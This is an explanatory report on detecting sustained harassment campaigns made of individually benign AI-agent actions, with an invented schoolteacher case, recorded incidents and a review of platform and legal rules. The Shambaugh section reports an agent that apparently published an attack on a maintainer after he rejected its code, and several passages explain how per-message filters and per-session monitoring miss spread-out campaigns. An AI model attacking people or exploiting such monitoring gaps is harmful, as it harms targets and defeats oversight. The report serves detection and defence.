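# Detecting sustained campaigns against one person built from individually benign agent actions

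## How harmless-looking acts add up to harassment

Online harassment is the use of the internet to hurt, frighten or control someone. Companies mostly defend against it by looking for bad content, such as a threat, a slur or a private photograph. But some harassment consists of polite emails, plausible reviews and routine complaints, any of which a reasonable person might send once. The damage comes from hundreds of them arriving over weeks, wherever the same person can be reached. AI systems can now write and send such messages without a person operating them, and companies need methods beyond ordinary content moderation to detect the pattern.

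### Terms

An *agent* is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by sending email, posting or opening accounts. The *operator* is the person or group that runs the agent and for whom it acts. Some operators direct every act, while others set a loose goal and don't supervise the agent. This complicates cases such as that of Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer who was the subject of a hostile article an agent published in 2026. The *target* is the one person the acts are aimed at. The target may have no account with any of the companies involved, and so no standing as a customer.

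A *session* is one run or conversation of an agent, after which its working context is normally cleared. An agent that wrote to a school on Monday may start Tuesday's session with no record of having done so, unless the operator or the product supplies notes. A *campaign* is a series of acts over time, aimed at one target, whose harm comes mainly from their combined effect. Forty death threats are a campaign in the everyday sense, but they pose a different problem because a filter can act on any single threat.

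The *AI provider* runs the model behind the agent and can see its prompts and tool calls (the instructions a model issues to send an email or submit a form). The *receiving service* is where the acts arrive, such as a mail host, social network, review site or public office.

### An invented example

Suppose someone with a grudge against a schoolteacher sets an agent to work for 30 days. The case and its numbers are invented. The agent uses 15 accounts, each consisting of an email address and any profiles opened under it.

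| Act | Total in 30 days | Per day | Per account in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails to the school | 90 | 3 | 6 |
| Reviews on sites that rate schools and teachers | 60 | 2 | 4 |
| Public replies on social media | 50 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Formal complaints, and sign-ups in the teacher's name | 40 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| All acts | 240 | 8 | 16 |

Each account acts about once every two days, less often than many ordinary users. The content is just as ordinary. One email asks how the teacher marks late homework. A review gives two stars and mentions disorganised lessons. A complaint asks an education office to confirm that the teacher's qualifications are current, and a sign-up form puts the teacher's name on the mailing list for a training course.

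The teacher and the school, however, receive eight new items every day. If someone has to read, log and answer each one, at 15 minutes per item, that takes 60 hours over the month. The teacher also has to explain one insubstantial complaint after another to the head teacher.

### Why a filter for single messages misses it

A typical filter scores each message by how likely it is to break a rule, and blocks or flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. The teacher's month is miserable because of how many messages there are, how long they go on and how many channels they come through, and a score based on a single message can't reflect any of these.

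Now suppose a real parent sends the school the same question about late homework. The two emails have the same text, so they get the same score, and a threshold low enough to stop the agent's email also stops the parent's. A better classifier does not help, because the email really is harmless and the current classifier already scores it correctly.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic faced this problem when they released a version of their model Claude that could operate a computer. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The same click could be part of testing an interface or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The researchers add that monitoring systems commonly total the flags from such classifiers into a violation rate for each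 user, but that this does not solve the problem. In the teacher's case, the rate is 0 flags in 240 acts.

Adding up raw scores instead of flags doesn't reliably separate a campaign from ordinary activity. Suppose every message scores 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of the campaign's 15 accounts then totals 0.32 over the month, while an innocent user with 100 posts totals 2, so adding up by account mostly measures how busy an account is. Adding up by operator gives 4.8 for the whole campaign, but an agent that answers customers for a small shop could reach that total in a couple of days. The difference is that the shop's 240 messages go to 240 people, while the campaign's all concern one person. A detector therefore needs data on whom each act is about, which the filter didn't need.

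Even that is not enough, because fifteen real parents with a real grievance could produce much the same counts as the agent does, and they would be entitled to do so.

There is little experimental evidence on how much harm repetition itself adds. Schoenebeck, Lampe and Triệu (2023), in *Online Harassment*, asked 615 American adults to rate four kinds of harassment, among them posting someone's home address with threats and harassing someone's family and friends. Each participant read about either a single incident or repeated ones, by either one harasser or a group. Participants rated repeated harassment as more harmful psychologically and sexually, but not physically. The psychological difference was small, about 0.18 on a seven-point scale, and barely statistically significant. The number of harassers made no significant difference.

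That small effect can't be applied to the teacher's case, because all four kinds of harassment in the experiment are serious the first time. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, publishing a home address scored 6.3 out of 7 for psychological harm, which leaves little room for repetition to raise the rating. A polite email would presumably start near the bottom of the scale, and the participants did not rate a series of ninety. The finding about groups may be relevant, since a single operator with 15 accounts looks like a group to the target. If people judge a group and a lone harasser to be about equally harmful, a detector has little reason to treat one operator using many names as the milder case.

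### Who can see what

The evidence of a campaign exists, but several parties hold pieces of it.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | One operator's prompts and tool calls, session by session | What happens after delivery; anything the operator does by hand or through another provider | Up to 240 acts, scattered over many sessions |
| Receiving service | Everything that arrives on its own channel, with the sending accounts | Other channels; the prompts behind the messages | The school's mail host: 90 emails, three a day |
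| Target | What arrives on every channel, some of it second-hand | Who is behind it, and whether that is one person or fifteen | Most of the 240 items, under 15 names |
| Operator | The goal, the accounts and the agent's record of its acts | Most of the effect on the target | The whole plan, and no reason to report it |

The AI provider is best placed to notice that the 15 names have one source, because all 15 may run from a single customer account. But Sumers and colleagues point out that human review of traffic no classifier has flagged is impractical at the scale of modern AI services and raises privacy concerns. So if the provider's checks treat each session separately, it can have all 240 acts on its servers without detecting the campaign. An operator who splits the work between two providers leaves each with half of the acts, and one who runs a downloaded model on a private computer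 may leave no provider with any record of them.

A receiving service has the opposite difficulty, because it sees only the actions that reach it. Three emails a day would not stand out to a school's mail host. The review site doesn't see the emails, and the education office, with perhaps a handful of complaints on file, sees neither the emails nor the reviews. The actions may be spread across a dozen organisations, some of which have no abuse team.

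That leaves the target, who can compare the emails, reviews and complaints and will probably be the first to suspect a connection. But the teacher's information is also incomplete, because the emails go to the school and the teacher hears of them from colleagues, while a complaint may sit in an office for weeks before anyone mentions it. The teacher also cannot show that 15 strangers are one operator. Someone who has seen only one of the reviews may think the teacher is just unable to take criticism.

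The operator comes closest to seeing everything, but an operator who leaves the agent unattended may not have read much of what it sent. So no single party sees the acts, their common source and their effect together.

### Where this fits among known kinds of abuse

Such campaigns predate agents, and security researchers already have a name for most of what happens to the teacher. *SoK*, by Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues, reviews more than 150 research papers and news stories and sorts online hate and harassment into seven classes, based on who is meant to see the attack, whether it needs text or images, and what the attacker must be able to do. Bullying, threats and sexual harassment fall under "toxic content", which an attacker can send without any special capability. Content filters suit this class best.

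Their class of "overloading" covers attacks that force a target to triage hundreds of notifications or comments, or that jam a channel until the target cannot use it. By definition, the target is meant to notice the attack, and the attack requires amplification, meaning coordinated action or some other multiplier. Examples include notification bombing, dogpiling (a crowd converging on one person, often to make them retract an opinion), brigading (an organised group flooding someone's comments) and mass negative reviews. The content can be toxic but need not be.

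The teacher's emails, reviews and public replies all count as overloading. The other 40 acts do not all fit one class. Thomas and colleagues define false reporting as deceiving an authority into acting against the target, which covers a formal complaint that makes a false accusation but not one that is true but trivial. Sign-ups in the teacher's name resemble their class of impersonation, but the nuisance comes mainly from the post and phone calls that follow, which are also overloading. A detector built for only one of these classes would miss part of the campaign.

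The overloading category fits the teacher's case badly in one respect. Its standard examples are bursts, such as a tool that sends thousands of text messages or a forum that raids a video channel. Eight acts a day do not stop the school's mailbox from working. They still create the burden of sorting and answering that overloading does, but they spread it over a month, so an alarm tuned to sudden spikes would not go off.

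Thomas and colleagues also explain why anti-spam methods work poorly against harassment. Security teams can often disrupt commercial abuse by making it unprofitable, but harassment has no profits to cut off. A spammer also needs as many victims as possible, whereas the operator in the example needs only one and is willing to go slowly.

The same researchers surveyed 50,000 people in 22 countries between 2016 and 2018. About 48% reported some kind of online abuse, and 5% reported sustained harassment or bullying. The question did not separate abusive messages from harmless-looking ones, so the 5% is not an estimate of how many people have faced campaigns as defined above. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Act 2021 review issues paper* (2024) covers the broader problem and lists "volumetric (pile-on) attacks" among the harms that Australia's existing law may not fully address.

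### What agents change

An agent reduces the effort a harassment campaign takes. Writing 240 separate messages by hand, at ten minutes each, takes 40 hours, and few people stay angry enough to do that. An agent needs an instruction, some accounts and a modest amount of computing. People also get bored, go on holiday or think better of it, while an agent on a standing assignment continues until someone stops it. The messages can also be harder to detect. A long-established way to catch bulk messages is to look for copies and near-copies, but a language model can write 90 emails that make the same complaint without sharing a sentence. What Thomas and colleagues call amplification used to require a crowd or a special tool, and one person can now achieve it with an agent.

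The tools for such a campaign are no longer specialised either. Meta released Muse, a personal agent, in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, can send email, browse and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. In December they became available on a $20-a-month plan, down from $100, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots "can take on ongoing responsibilities", and they keep working after the user has closed the app.

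None of this shows that people are using Muse or Dots to harass anyone. The figures are counts of accounts, and the advertised uses are chores such as finding a cheaper internet plan. The available monitoring evidence is mildly reassuring, though old. In February 2025, Sumers and colleagues reported that Claude regularly refused requests that broke Anthropic's rules, and that the worst real misuse of its computer-operating feature, excluding known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam. But that was an early product with far fewer users. A refusal also depends on the model recognising a request as harmful, and little about a request for one polite email to a school looks harmful.

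Mass adoption also makes detection harder for the receiving service. When an agent writes from its user's own mailbox, the message may look like any other from that person, and millions of harmless messages will arrive the same way. Treating all agent-written mail as suspect would therefore be useless, even if a mail host could identify it. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. If those addresses are recognisable, a mail host could at least tell which messages came from an agent and which AI provider to ask about them, but it would still not know about the reviews.

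## What recorded cases show

None of the recorded cases below fully matches the schoolteacher example. In one, an agent acted mostly unsupervised but attacked its target only once. In the longer cases, people sent most of the material themselves, and much of it was openly abusive. The cases are still useful for building a detector because they show which company held which evidence and what finally led someone to investigate.

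### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change proposed by an agent going by the name MJ Rathbun. The agent then attacked him in a 1,100-word post on its own blog. According to Janelle Shane's blog AI Weirdness, the post called him a prejudiced gatekeeper. The agent also linked to the post in the discussion of the rejected code, where Shambaugh was likely to see it.

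All of this went through GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work. Activity there is public, so Shambaugh could reconstruct the agent's timetable himself. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog, he reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into that period.

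If GitHub had set an alarm for activity that ran longer than a human could keep up, it would have gone off only after the attack was online, because eight hours of steady work looks like an ordinary working day. It would also have gone off for every harmless coding agent that someone left running over a weekend. Timing can show that an account is automated, but it is weak evidence of whether the account is hostile. Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity by time of day and concluded that the pattern probably reflected when American users were active, since the agent spent much of its time responding to them.

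A better clue was that, within about eight hours, one account had its code refused by a named person and published a long article about that person. GitHub had a record of both events, but to connect them, a system would have had to read the article and work out whom it was about. A disappointed human contributor might also legitimately publish such an article.

The AI providers were worse placed to notice the pattern. The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later, and Shambaugh discussed their account in another post on The Shamblog. The operator said that the agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and switched between models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything it did. One provider's model may have handled the rejected code and another's the article about the person who rejected it. The agent's configuration file contained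 the line "Each session, you wake up fresh", followed by an instruction to treat a set of files as its memory. Those files were stored on the operator's virtual machine, so a provider would have seen them only when the agent loaded them into a prompt.

The operator's instructions also contained little to flag. The operator says they told the agent to set reminders to check for mentions and reply to them, and says their own messages were mostly five to ten words long, such as "respond how you want". The configuration file included "Don't stand down", but also a rule against being an asshole. Shambaugh found no sign of conventional jailbreaking (tricks that get a model past its safety training).

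How far the agent acted alone is uncertain, and Shambaugh gives odds:

- **75%** that it wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it. The research and the long posts came too fast for a person, their style differs from the operator's, and the agent later apologised and made no other attacks, which does not fit a trolling motive.
- **20%** that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. The operator is anonymous, could have sent instructions at any point in the 59 hours, and waited six days to come forward. Nobody outside has logs of anything except the GitHub activity.
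- **5%** that there was no autonomous agent, and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it by hand.

These estimates come from one man, who was the target, but he gives the evidence for each. If the version he considers most likely is right, the evidence would have been in what the agent wrote and did, and a provider that checked operators' prompts for hostile instructions would have found none.

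The agent kept proposing code to other projects, and its GitHub account became inactive only after the operator had come forward and Shambaugh had asked for a shutdown. The case is good evidence of how a record splits between companies, but it is weak evidence about long campaigns because it involved a single agent that took very few actions against Shambaugh.

In a milder case, an agent sent Shane six emails within one minute. A mail host could spot that burst by counting messages, but the longer cases unfolded much more slowly.

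### Doe v. OpenAI

On 9 April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco over an ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. The following is her account, except where another source is named. Her lawyers did not have his chat logs when they filed, so they worked from documents he had sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, and emails to OpenAI on which he had copied her.

According to the complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the man used ChatGPT after the break-up to produce dozens of reports on Doe that looked like clinical assessments. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. ChatGPT wrote the material but he distributed it, so this was a chatbot case, not an agent case. Doe alleges that OpenAI had several chances to notice.

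| Date | What OpenAI had in front of it | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | An automated flag on the account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" | Closed the account, then rejected the man's appeal the same day |
| 29 August | The same account, which a staff member looked at again | Restored it and apologised to him |
| By 31 August | Emails from the man, one with a link to a report that scored Doe under her full name | Replied about his login problem |
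| 13 November | A notice from Doe with his name, his email address and a description of the reports | Replied the next day that this was "extremely serious and troubling", and did not write again |

The August flag was for a different danger, and Doe's lawyers do not identify what set it off. If the reviewer's job was only to decide whether the man was working on weapons, restoring the account may have been correct. A reviewer who also checked the rest of the account might have found the reports on Doe. Any company that sorts its alarms by type of harm runs this risk, because a reviewer can rule out the flagged harm and restore the account without checking for others.

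Doe's lawyers also say that the account under review contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But their evidence is a screenshot that the man sent Doe on about 25 September, almost four weeks after the review, so the conversations may not have existed in August. In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, the law professor Volokh (2026) suggests that the title about suffocation refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women starves fetuses of oxygen. Volokh calls this guesswork, but the complaint's list of the man's files includes a paper on that theory. An alarming title is a reason to read the conversation, but it is weak evidence of what the conversation contains.

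The reports on Doe are closer to the problem of harmless-looking acts. People often ask a chatbot to help them make sense of a break-up, so one such request would not stand out, but dozens of scored assessments of the same woman would if someone counted them by the person they were about. If Doe is right, OpenAI's servers held all of them. The company could not tell from the chats alone how widely the man was sending them. Doe could, and she told OpenAI in her November notice, so from then on one company had both kinds of evidence.

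The individual acts were not entirely innocent, however. OpenAI's usage policies, as Doe quotes them, already prohibited scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits. A reviewer who opened one of the reports might have had grounds to act without counting the others.

Doe says the man left her a disturbing voicemail two days after her notice and was threatening her with physical harm by the end of December. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, then ordered his release on 8 April because the state had failed to move him to a mental health facility in time.

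Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports OpenAI's first response. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the filing, had suspended the relevant accounts, and had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), OpenAI also said it suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That claim is hard to reconcile with the November notice and reply, unless "the situation" means the man's release or the coming lawsuit.

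Suspending an account does not stop its owner from opening another. Doe's emergency request, *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), therefore also asked the court to make OpenAI ensure that the man had not created new accounts. According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*, OpenAI agreed to block the account but rejected her other requests, including one to tell her if he tried to get back in.

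On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. OpenAI had argued that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose would violate constitutional protections for speech. Volokh agrees that such a court order raises serious free-speech concerns, but sees no such problem when a company voluntarily cuts off a user. Kahn did not decide whether Doe's allegations are true. The logs should make it much clearer what OpenAI could have detected, and when.

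### Chatbots posing as a professor

In January 2025, James Florence of Massachusetts agreed to plead guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one count of possessing child pornography. The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025) describes the case from court documents. Florence's main target was a university professor who had once been his friend. He also targeted six other women and a 17-year-old girl.

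Florence used CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, services where people design chatbot characters for others to talk to. He made characters that impersonated the professor and gave them personal details such as her home address and her husband's workplace. A stranger who asked one of these chatbots where she lived could get her real address and an invitation to come over. Strangers pulled into her driveway and parked outside the house.

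The evidence was scattered. The chatbot companies held the characters and the conversations, while X, Reddit, Craigslist and Linktree hosted other accounts that Florence used to impersonate or humiliate the professor. Each visitor presumably thought that the professor had invited him, and she saw the cars. Her name and address connected all of these, but no single company could follow them from one site to the next.

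Some of this could have been detected without looking for a pattern. A sexual chatbot that gives out a real woman's address is harmful on its own, and JanitorAI could in principle have caught it from the character's description. But an invented character can also have a name, a job and an address, so a check would have to establish that the details belonged to a living person who had not agreed to their use. Neither chatbot company responded to The Guardian's request for comment.

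Between the end of January 2023 and August 2024, the professor and her husband received about 60 texts, calls and emails. That is roughly three a month, compared with eight items a day in the schoolteacher's case. A threshold based on daily messages would never have detected it. The couple nevertheless installed cameras and hung sleigh bells on the inside door handles so they would hear anyone come in. Some of the 60 messages were notices that her picture and details had appeared on another site, so the count leaves out most of the activity elsewhere.

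### "Cyber special operations"

Florence worked alone, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes harassment on an institutional scale. OpenAI discovered the operation through a single ChatGPT account, whose user it links to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The reports described 300 operators in one province alone, similar teams in others, thousands of accounts (many of them fake), and more than 100 tactics.

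OpenAI learned of the operations because a user asked ChatGPT to edit reports describing them. The posts that its investigators then found on the open web did not appear to come from its models. A monitor that looked only for abusive text written by ChatGPT would have missed the operations, because the task was ordinary office editing and the evidence was in what the reports described. OpenAI was also lucky, since the user said the teams were already running Chinese models on their own machines and could presumably have edited the reports there.

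In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same operation, which had gone ahead despite the refusal.

Of the targets OpenAI names, Hui Bo, a dissident who posts on X, is the closest match to the campaigns this report covers. The user claimed that operators posted abuse under Hui's posts, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of reports against his replies. They also claimed to have set up dozens of accounts that resembled his, so that people searching for him would find the copies. A single report to a moderator is routine, and some of these may have flagged replies that did break a rule. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had filed the reports, but in November 2025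 it found that X had restricted Hui's account and that copies appeared ahead of the real one in searches. If the claims are true, the operators harmed Hui through X's own enforcement system, and a detector that treated a large number of complaints as evidence against him would have helped them.

OpenAI's investigators found five accounts on the social network Bluesky that appeared to impersonate Hui. The accounts would not look odd individually, but all were created on 5 December 2024. The investigators also found an X account that posted nine replies to a tweet by the dissident Li Ying, known online as Teacher Li, over five days in January 2025. The replies included insults to Li and to a human-rights group. The account then posted nothing until November, when it targeted Takaichi. A system that kept only 30 days of records could not have connected the two periods of activity.

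Much of the rest was crude and gave a content filter something to detect. According to the user's reports, operators announced the death of the dissident Jie Lijian with fake obituaries and pictures of a gravestone, and such claims did spread on the Chinese internet in August 2023. Operators also claimed to have used more than 50 fake accounts against a pro-Taiwan account on X and to have sent its owner terrorist images.

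It is hard to judge how well any of this worked. In one update the user counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got more than 300 shares or comments. That is under 0.3%, which would be a poor result for propaganda. Low engagement matters less for harassment, because a reply that nobody else reads can still reach its target. The user's reports also mention dissidents who posted less or gave up entirely. OpenAI says it can neither prove nor disprove all of the claims, partly because only the social media platforms have access to some of the evidence. People writing status reports may also have reason to exaggerate.

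Li Ying appeared again a few months later in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), which describes another group of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese firm working for provincial governments. The accounts asked ChatGPT for public information about Li and for short insulting comments, and the models refused to write personal attacks on him. They also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social networks, which a marketing agency might also want. Uploaded work reports again revealed the accounts' purpose. The requests for insults were easier to catch than those for public facts about Li or for login code, which would probably have passed any check that looked at each request alone.

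### Why there is no count

On 14 November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias posted a request for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and asked whether anyone was collecting them. Matias (2026) linked to one example, Shambaugh's, which was then nine months old. The request does not prove that nobody is counting such cases, but the existing public collections are not designed for that purpose.

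The AI Incident Database lists the Florence case as *Incident 916*. The entry is based only on a Justice Department press release and The Guardian's article. Its incident date is the month of the plea agreement, after the harassment had ended. An automatic classifier filed it under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", where someone looking for harassment might not think to search. The description also puts the start of the AI-driven tactics around 2017, which is probably a mix-up, since The Guardian gives 2017 as the year the stalking of the professor began.

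The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news reports. One entry, *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking and Harassment* (2026), covers the Doe case the day after she sued. Its machine-written summary states as fact Doe's allegation that OpenAI "failed to restrict the user's access". A count of entries in these collections would mostly measure news coverage, and anyone making one would need to check the sources to separate findings from claims.

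News coverage depends in turn on who notices. Shambaugh and Doe made their own cases public, and OpenAI found the Chinese operations because someone used its product for paperwork. Shambaugh, who calls himself "a uniquely well-prepared first target", already knew how such agents worked, had removed his personal information from data brokers, and had hours to write a public reply on the day of the attack. Doe had a law firm. A commenter under one of Shambaugh's posts said they had to delete a social media page after a stalker's 300 bots flooded it with insults. The comment alone can't be verified, and a database built on news reports would not include it. A target who receives only polite questions has even less evidence to show a reporter.

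The known cases don't give a base rate, which is the share of all people or accounts that are really part of a campaign. Their small number doesn't show that campaigns are rare, particularly as personal agents reached a mass market only in the autumn of 2026. The cases also lean towards open abuse, because victims can prove it and journalists can describe it. If a company tuned a detector on them, it could easily duplicate its existing filters, which already recognise threats and insults.

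## Writing a rule that judges the pattern

Building a detector requires a written definition of a campaign. "A series of acts whose harm comes mainly from their combined effect" is good enough for discussion, but a reviewer can't apply it because it doesn't specify how many acts make a series or how to recognise the harm. Platforms and legislators have written rules about repeated conduct for years, with human harassers in mind. Almost all of these rules require something besides repetition, such as coordination, bad intent, distress or a vulnerable target, and that extra requirement usually determines whether a rule covers a campaign of polite messages.

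### Platform rules

YouTube changed its harassment policy in 2019 after video makers told the company that harassment is sometimes a pattern of repeated behaviour across many uploads, "even if any individual video doesn't cross our policy line" (*An update to our harassment policy*). A channel that "repeatedly brush[es] up against" the policy loses its ability to earn money on the site. If the channel repeatedly harasses someone, YouTube may also remove its videos, issue strikes or close the channel.

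This rule applies to one channel at a time and doesn't require coordination, proof of intent or evidence of distress. It doesn't specify a number of videos or a period. But "brush up against" implies that each video comes close to breaking a rule. That suits a channel that repeatedly posts such videos, but not a campaign built from actions like asking about late homework, which don't come close to breaking a rule.

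The current wording is narrower. Under its *Harassment & cyberbullying policies*, YouTube may act "in some rare cases" against a creator who repeatedly targets, insults and abuses an identifiable person across several uploads because of "intrinsic attributes", such as membership of a protected group, physical traits or having survived abuse. YouTube also bans brigading, by which it means encouraging coordinated abuse of a person, on or off the site. Both provisions now depend on abuse, and a filter that checks one video at a time could find much of it.

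Meta went further in October 2021, when its head of safety, Davis, announced in *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* that it would remove coordinated mass harassment of people at heightened risk of offline harm, "even if the content on its own wouldn't violate our policies". A campaign detector needs this principle, but Meta applies it to only some people. Meta's current policy, *Bullying and harassment*, has four branches with different conditions.

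| Who is behind the harassment | Who is protected, and where | Must the content itself be bad? | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | People at heightened risk of offline harm, anywhere on the service | No | Removes the harassment |
| Anyone | Any individual, on "personal surfaces" such as an inbox or profile | Yes. It must break the bullying rules for private individuals, or be objectionable and based on a protected characteristic | Removes the harassment |
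| A state or state-affiliated network | Any individual, anywhere | No | Disables the accounts |
| Another "adversarial network" | Any individual, anywhere | Usually. It must break the bullying rules for private individuals, target a protected characteristic, or be content or behaviour "deemed to be objectionable in local context" | Disables the accounts |

The heightened-risk list covers human rights defenders, minors, victims of violent events, election officials, opposition figures in at-risk countries during elections, dissidents targeted for their dissent, ethnic and religious minorities in conflict zones, and members of other designated at-risk groups. It would include a 15-year-old pupil but not the pupil's teacher. If each received hundreds of polite messages, Meta could act for the pupil without finding fault with any single message. It could act for the teacher only by showing that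 the content was objectionable or that a state was involved, or by relying on the vague last clause about local context. The policy sets no number for "mass" and no time span, and Meta lists the whole rule among those it needs extra information to enforce.

A simpler provision in the same policy may be more useful. It protects everyone, including public figures, from repeated unwanted contact, even if the contact is uncoordinated and its content is harmless. Meta says it sometimes requires a report from the target to establish that the contact is unwanted.

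Two months after announcing the mass-harassment rule, Meta published its first removals of networks for brigading and for mass reporting. In *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, Gleicher describes a network that originated in Italy and France and belonged to the anti-vaccination movement V_V. Its members used real, duplicate and fake accounts to flood the posts of doctors, journalists and elected officials with comments. A second network, in Vietnam, filed false reports against activists and other government critics to get them removed from Facebook. Some targets drew hundreds of complaints and others thousands. OpenAI's Chinese user later claimed that operators had used the same false-reporting tactic against Hui Bo on X.

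Both of Gleicher's definitions refer to networks where "people work together". That wording fits V_V, but it's unclear whether it fits one person with 15 accounts and an agent, since no one else is involved. A company adapting these rules for agents should write "accounts under common control or acting together", so that the rules also cover a lone operator.

Meta's critics object more to how Meta applies the rule than to its wording. *Policies vs. Enforcement* (Caraballo, 2024) argues that Meta refused to apply the mass-harassment rule to Libs of TikTok, an account with a very large following that singles out teachers, health workers and LGBTQ people, among others. It cites 41 threats of violence linked to the account's posts. The account does not openly tell its followers to harass anyone, so it is hard to decide whether the harassment is "directed", as the rule requires. Caraballo is an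 advocate and the piece is a polemic, but it quotes Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, describing the same difficulty from inside a company. An executive there liked to look "within the four walls of the tweet", and judged that way, the posts did not clearly break a rule.

Caraballo also objects that Meta makes private targets report the posts themselves. Targets may not know they have to, or may not have an account to report from. The lack of an account would be a common problem in agent campaigns, where the target is often not a customer of anyone involved.

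### Statutes

Legislators have mostly used the idea of a "course of conduct". Section 2261A of the US criminal code, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime to use the mail, the internet or a similar service for a course of conduct aimed at another person, if the offender intends to kill, injure, harass or intimidate that person, or to put them under surveillance for one of those purposes. The conduct must also either make the target reasonably fear death or serious injury, for themselves or for a close relative or partner, or cause "substantial emotional distress" to any of these people. An attempt to cause such distress is enough, as is conduct that would reasonably be expected to cause it.

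The number of acts is easy to specify. FindLaw reproduces the definition of a course of conduct as "2 or more acts, evidencing a continuity of purpose". The definition sets no maximum gap between the acts.

Britain's *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* also requires conduct on at least two occasions in relation to one person. Harassment includes causing alarm or distress, and conduct includes speech. The main difference from the US law is that prosecutors in England and Wales don't have to prove that the offender meant to harass. They can instead prove that the offender ought to have known that the conduct was harassment, which depends on whether "a reasonable person in possession of the same information" would think it was. The Act provides defences for preventing or detecting crime, for acting under a legal power, and for conduct that was reasonable in the circumstances.

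Several details of the Act suit the teacher's case better than anything in the platform rules:

- The conduct has to be "in relation to" the person, so an email about the teacher to the head teacher can count.
- The Act's examples of acts associated with stalking include contacting someone by any means, and publishing material that relates to a person or pretends to come from them. The second would cover sign-ups in the teacher's name.
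- A separate provision covers someone who harasses two or more people, even once each, in order to make anybody do something they needn't do or stop doing something they're entitled to do. An agent that upset six school governors with one message each, to get the teacher dismissed, might fall under it.
- The victim can sue, and a court can award damages for anxiety as well as financial loss.

Because the threshold is as low as two occasions, judges keep quarrels between neighbours out of the criminal courts by asking how serious the conduct was. *Protection from Harassment Act 1997 (PHA)*, by the law firm Humphreys, quotes a judgment that separates "unattractive, even unreasonable" conduct from conduct that is "oppressive and unacceptable".

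Both countries' tests are hard to apply when nobody supervises the agent. An operator who tells an agent to make a teacher's life difficult has the intent and the knowledge even if the agent writes the emails, but one who sets a vague goal and doesn't read the logs may have neither. If the account Scott Shambaugh favours of his own case is right, and the agent wrote its attack without direction, a US prosecutor would struggle to show that the operator intended to harass anyone. A British prosecutor could try to argue that the operator ought to have known, but "the same information" would then mean only the little the operator had looked at. A company writing its own rules can avoid this problem by holding operators responsible for whatever their agents send.

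Japan's Anti-stalking Act, summarised in the Council of Europe's *Japan*, uses a different extra condition. It covers silent calls and repeated contact that continues after the person has refused it, but only where the motive is affection or something close to it. That motive requirement would exclude most grudges. The refusal condition is worth borrowing because refusals often appear in message logs.

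The European Union's Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women protects victims of either sex from the online offences it defines. In the text published by the Council of the EU, cyber stalking means repeated or continuous surveillance of someone's movements and activities without consent, where serious harm is likely. Cyber harassment takes four forms. Two of them, sending unsolicited pictures of genitals and publishing someone's personal data to incite others against them, don't depend on a pattern. The other two do:

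- repeatedly threatening a person, at least where the threats are to commit crimes and are likely to make the person seriously fear for their safety or that of dependants;
- joining with other people in public conduct that threatens or insults a person and is likely to cause serious psychological harm.

The preamble gives "pile-on harassment by a significant amount of people" as an example of the second. Neither covers a polite campaign. The requirement for "other persons" also means, oddly, that 15 people who insult someone together may be committing an offence, while one person who does the same with 15 accounts is not. These are minimum rules, so member states may go further.

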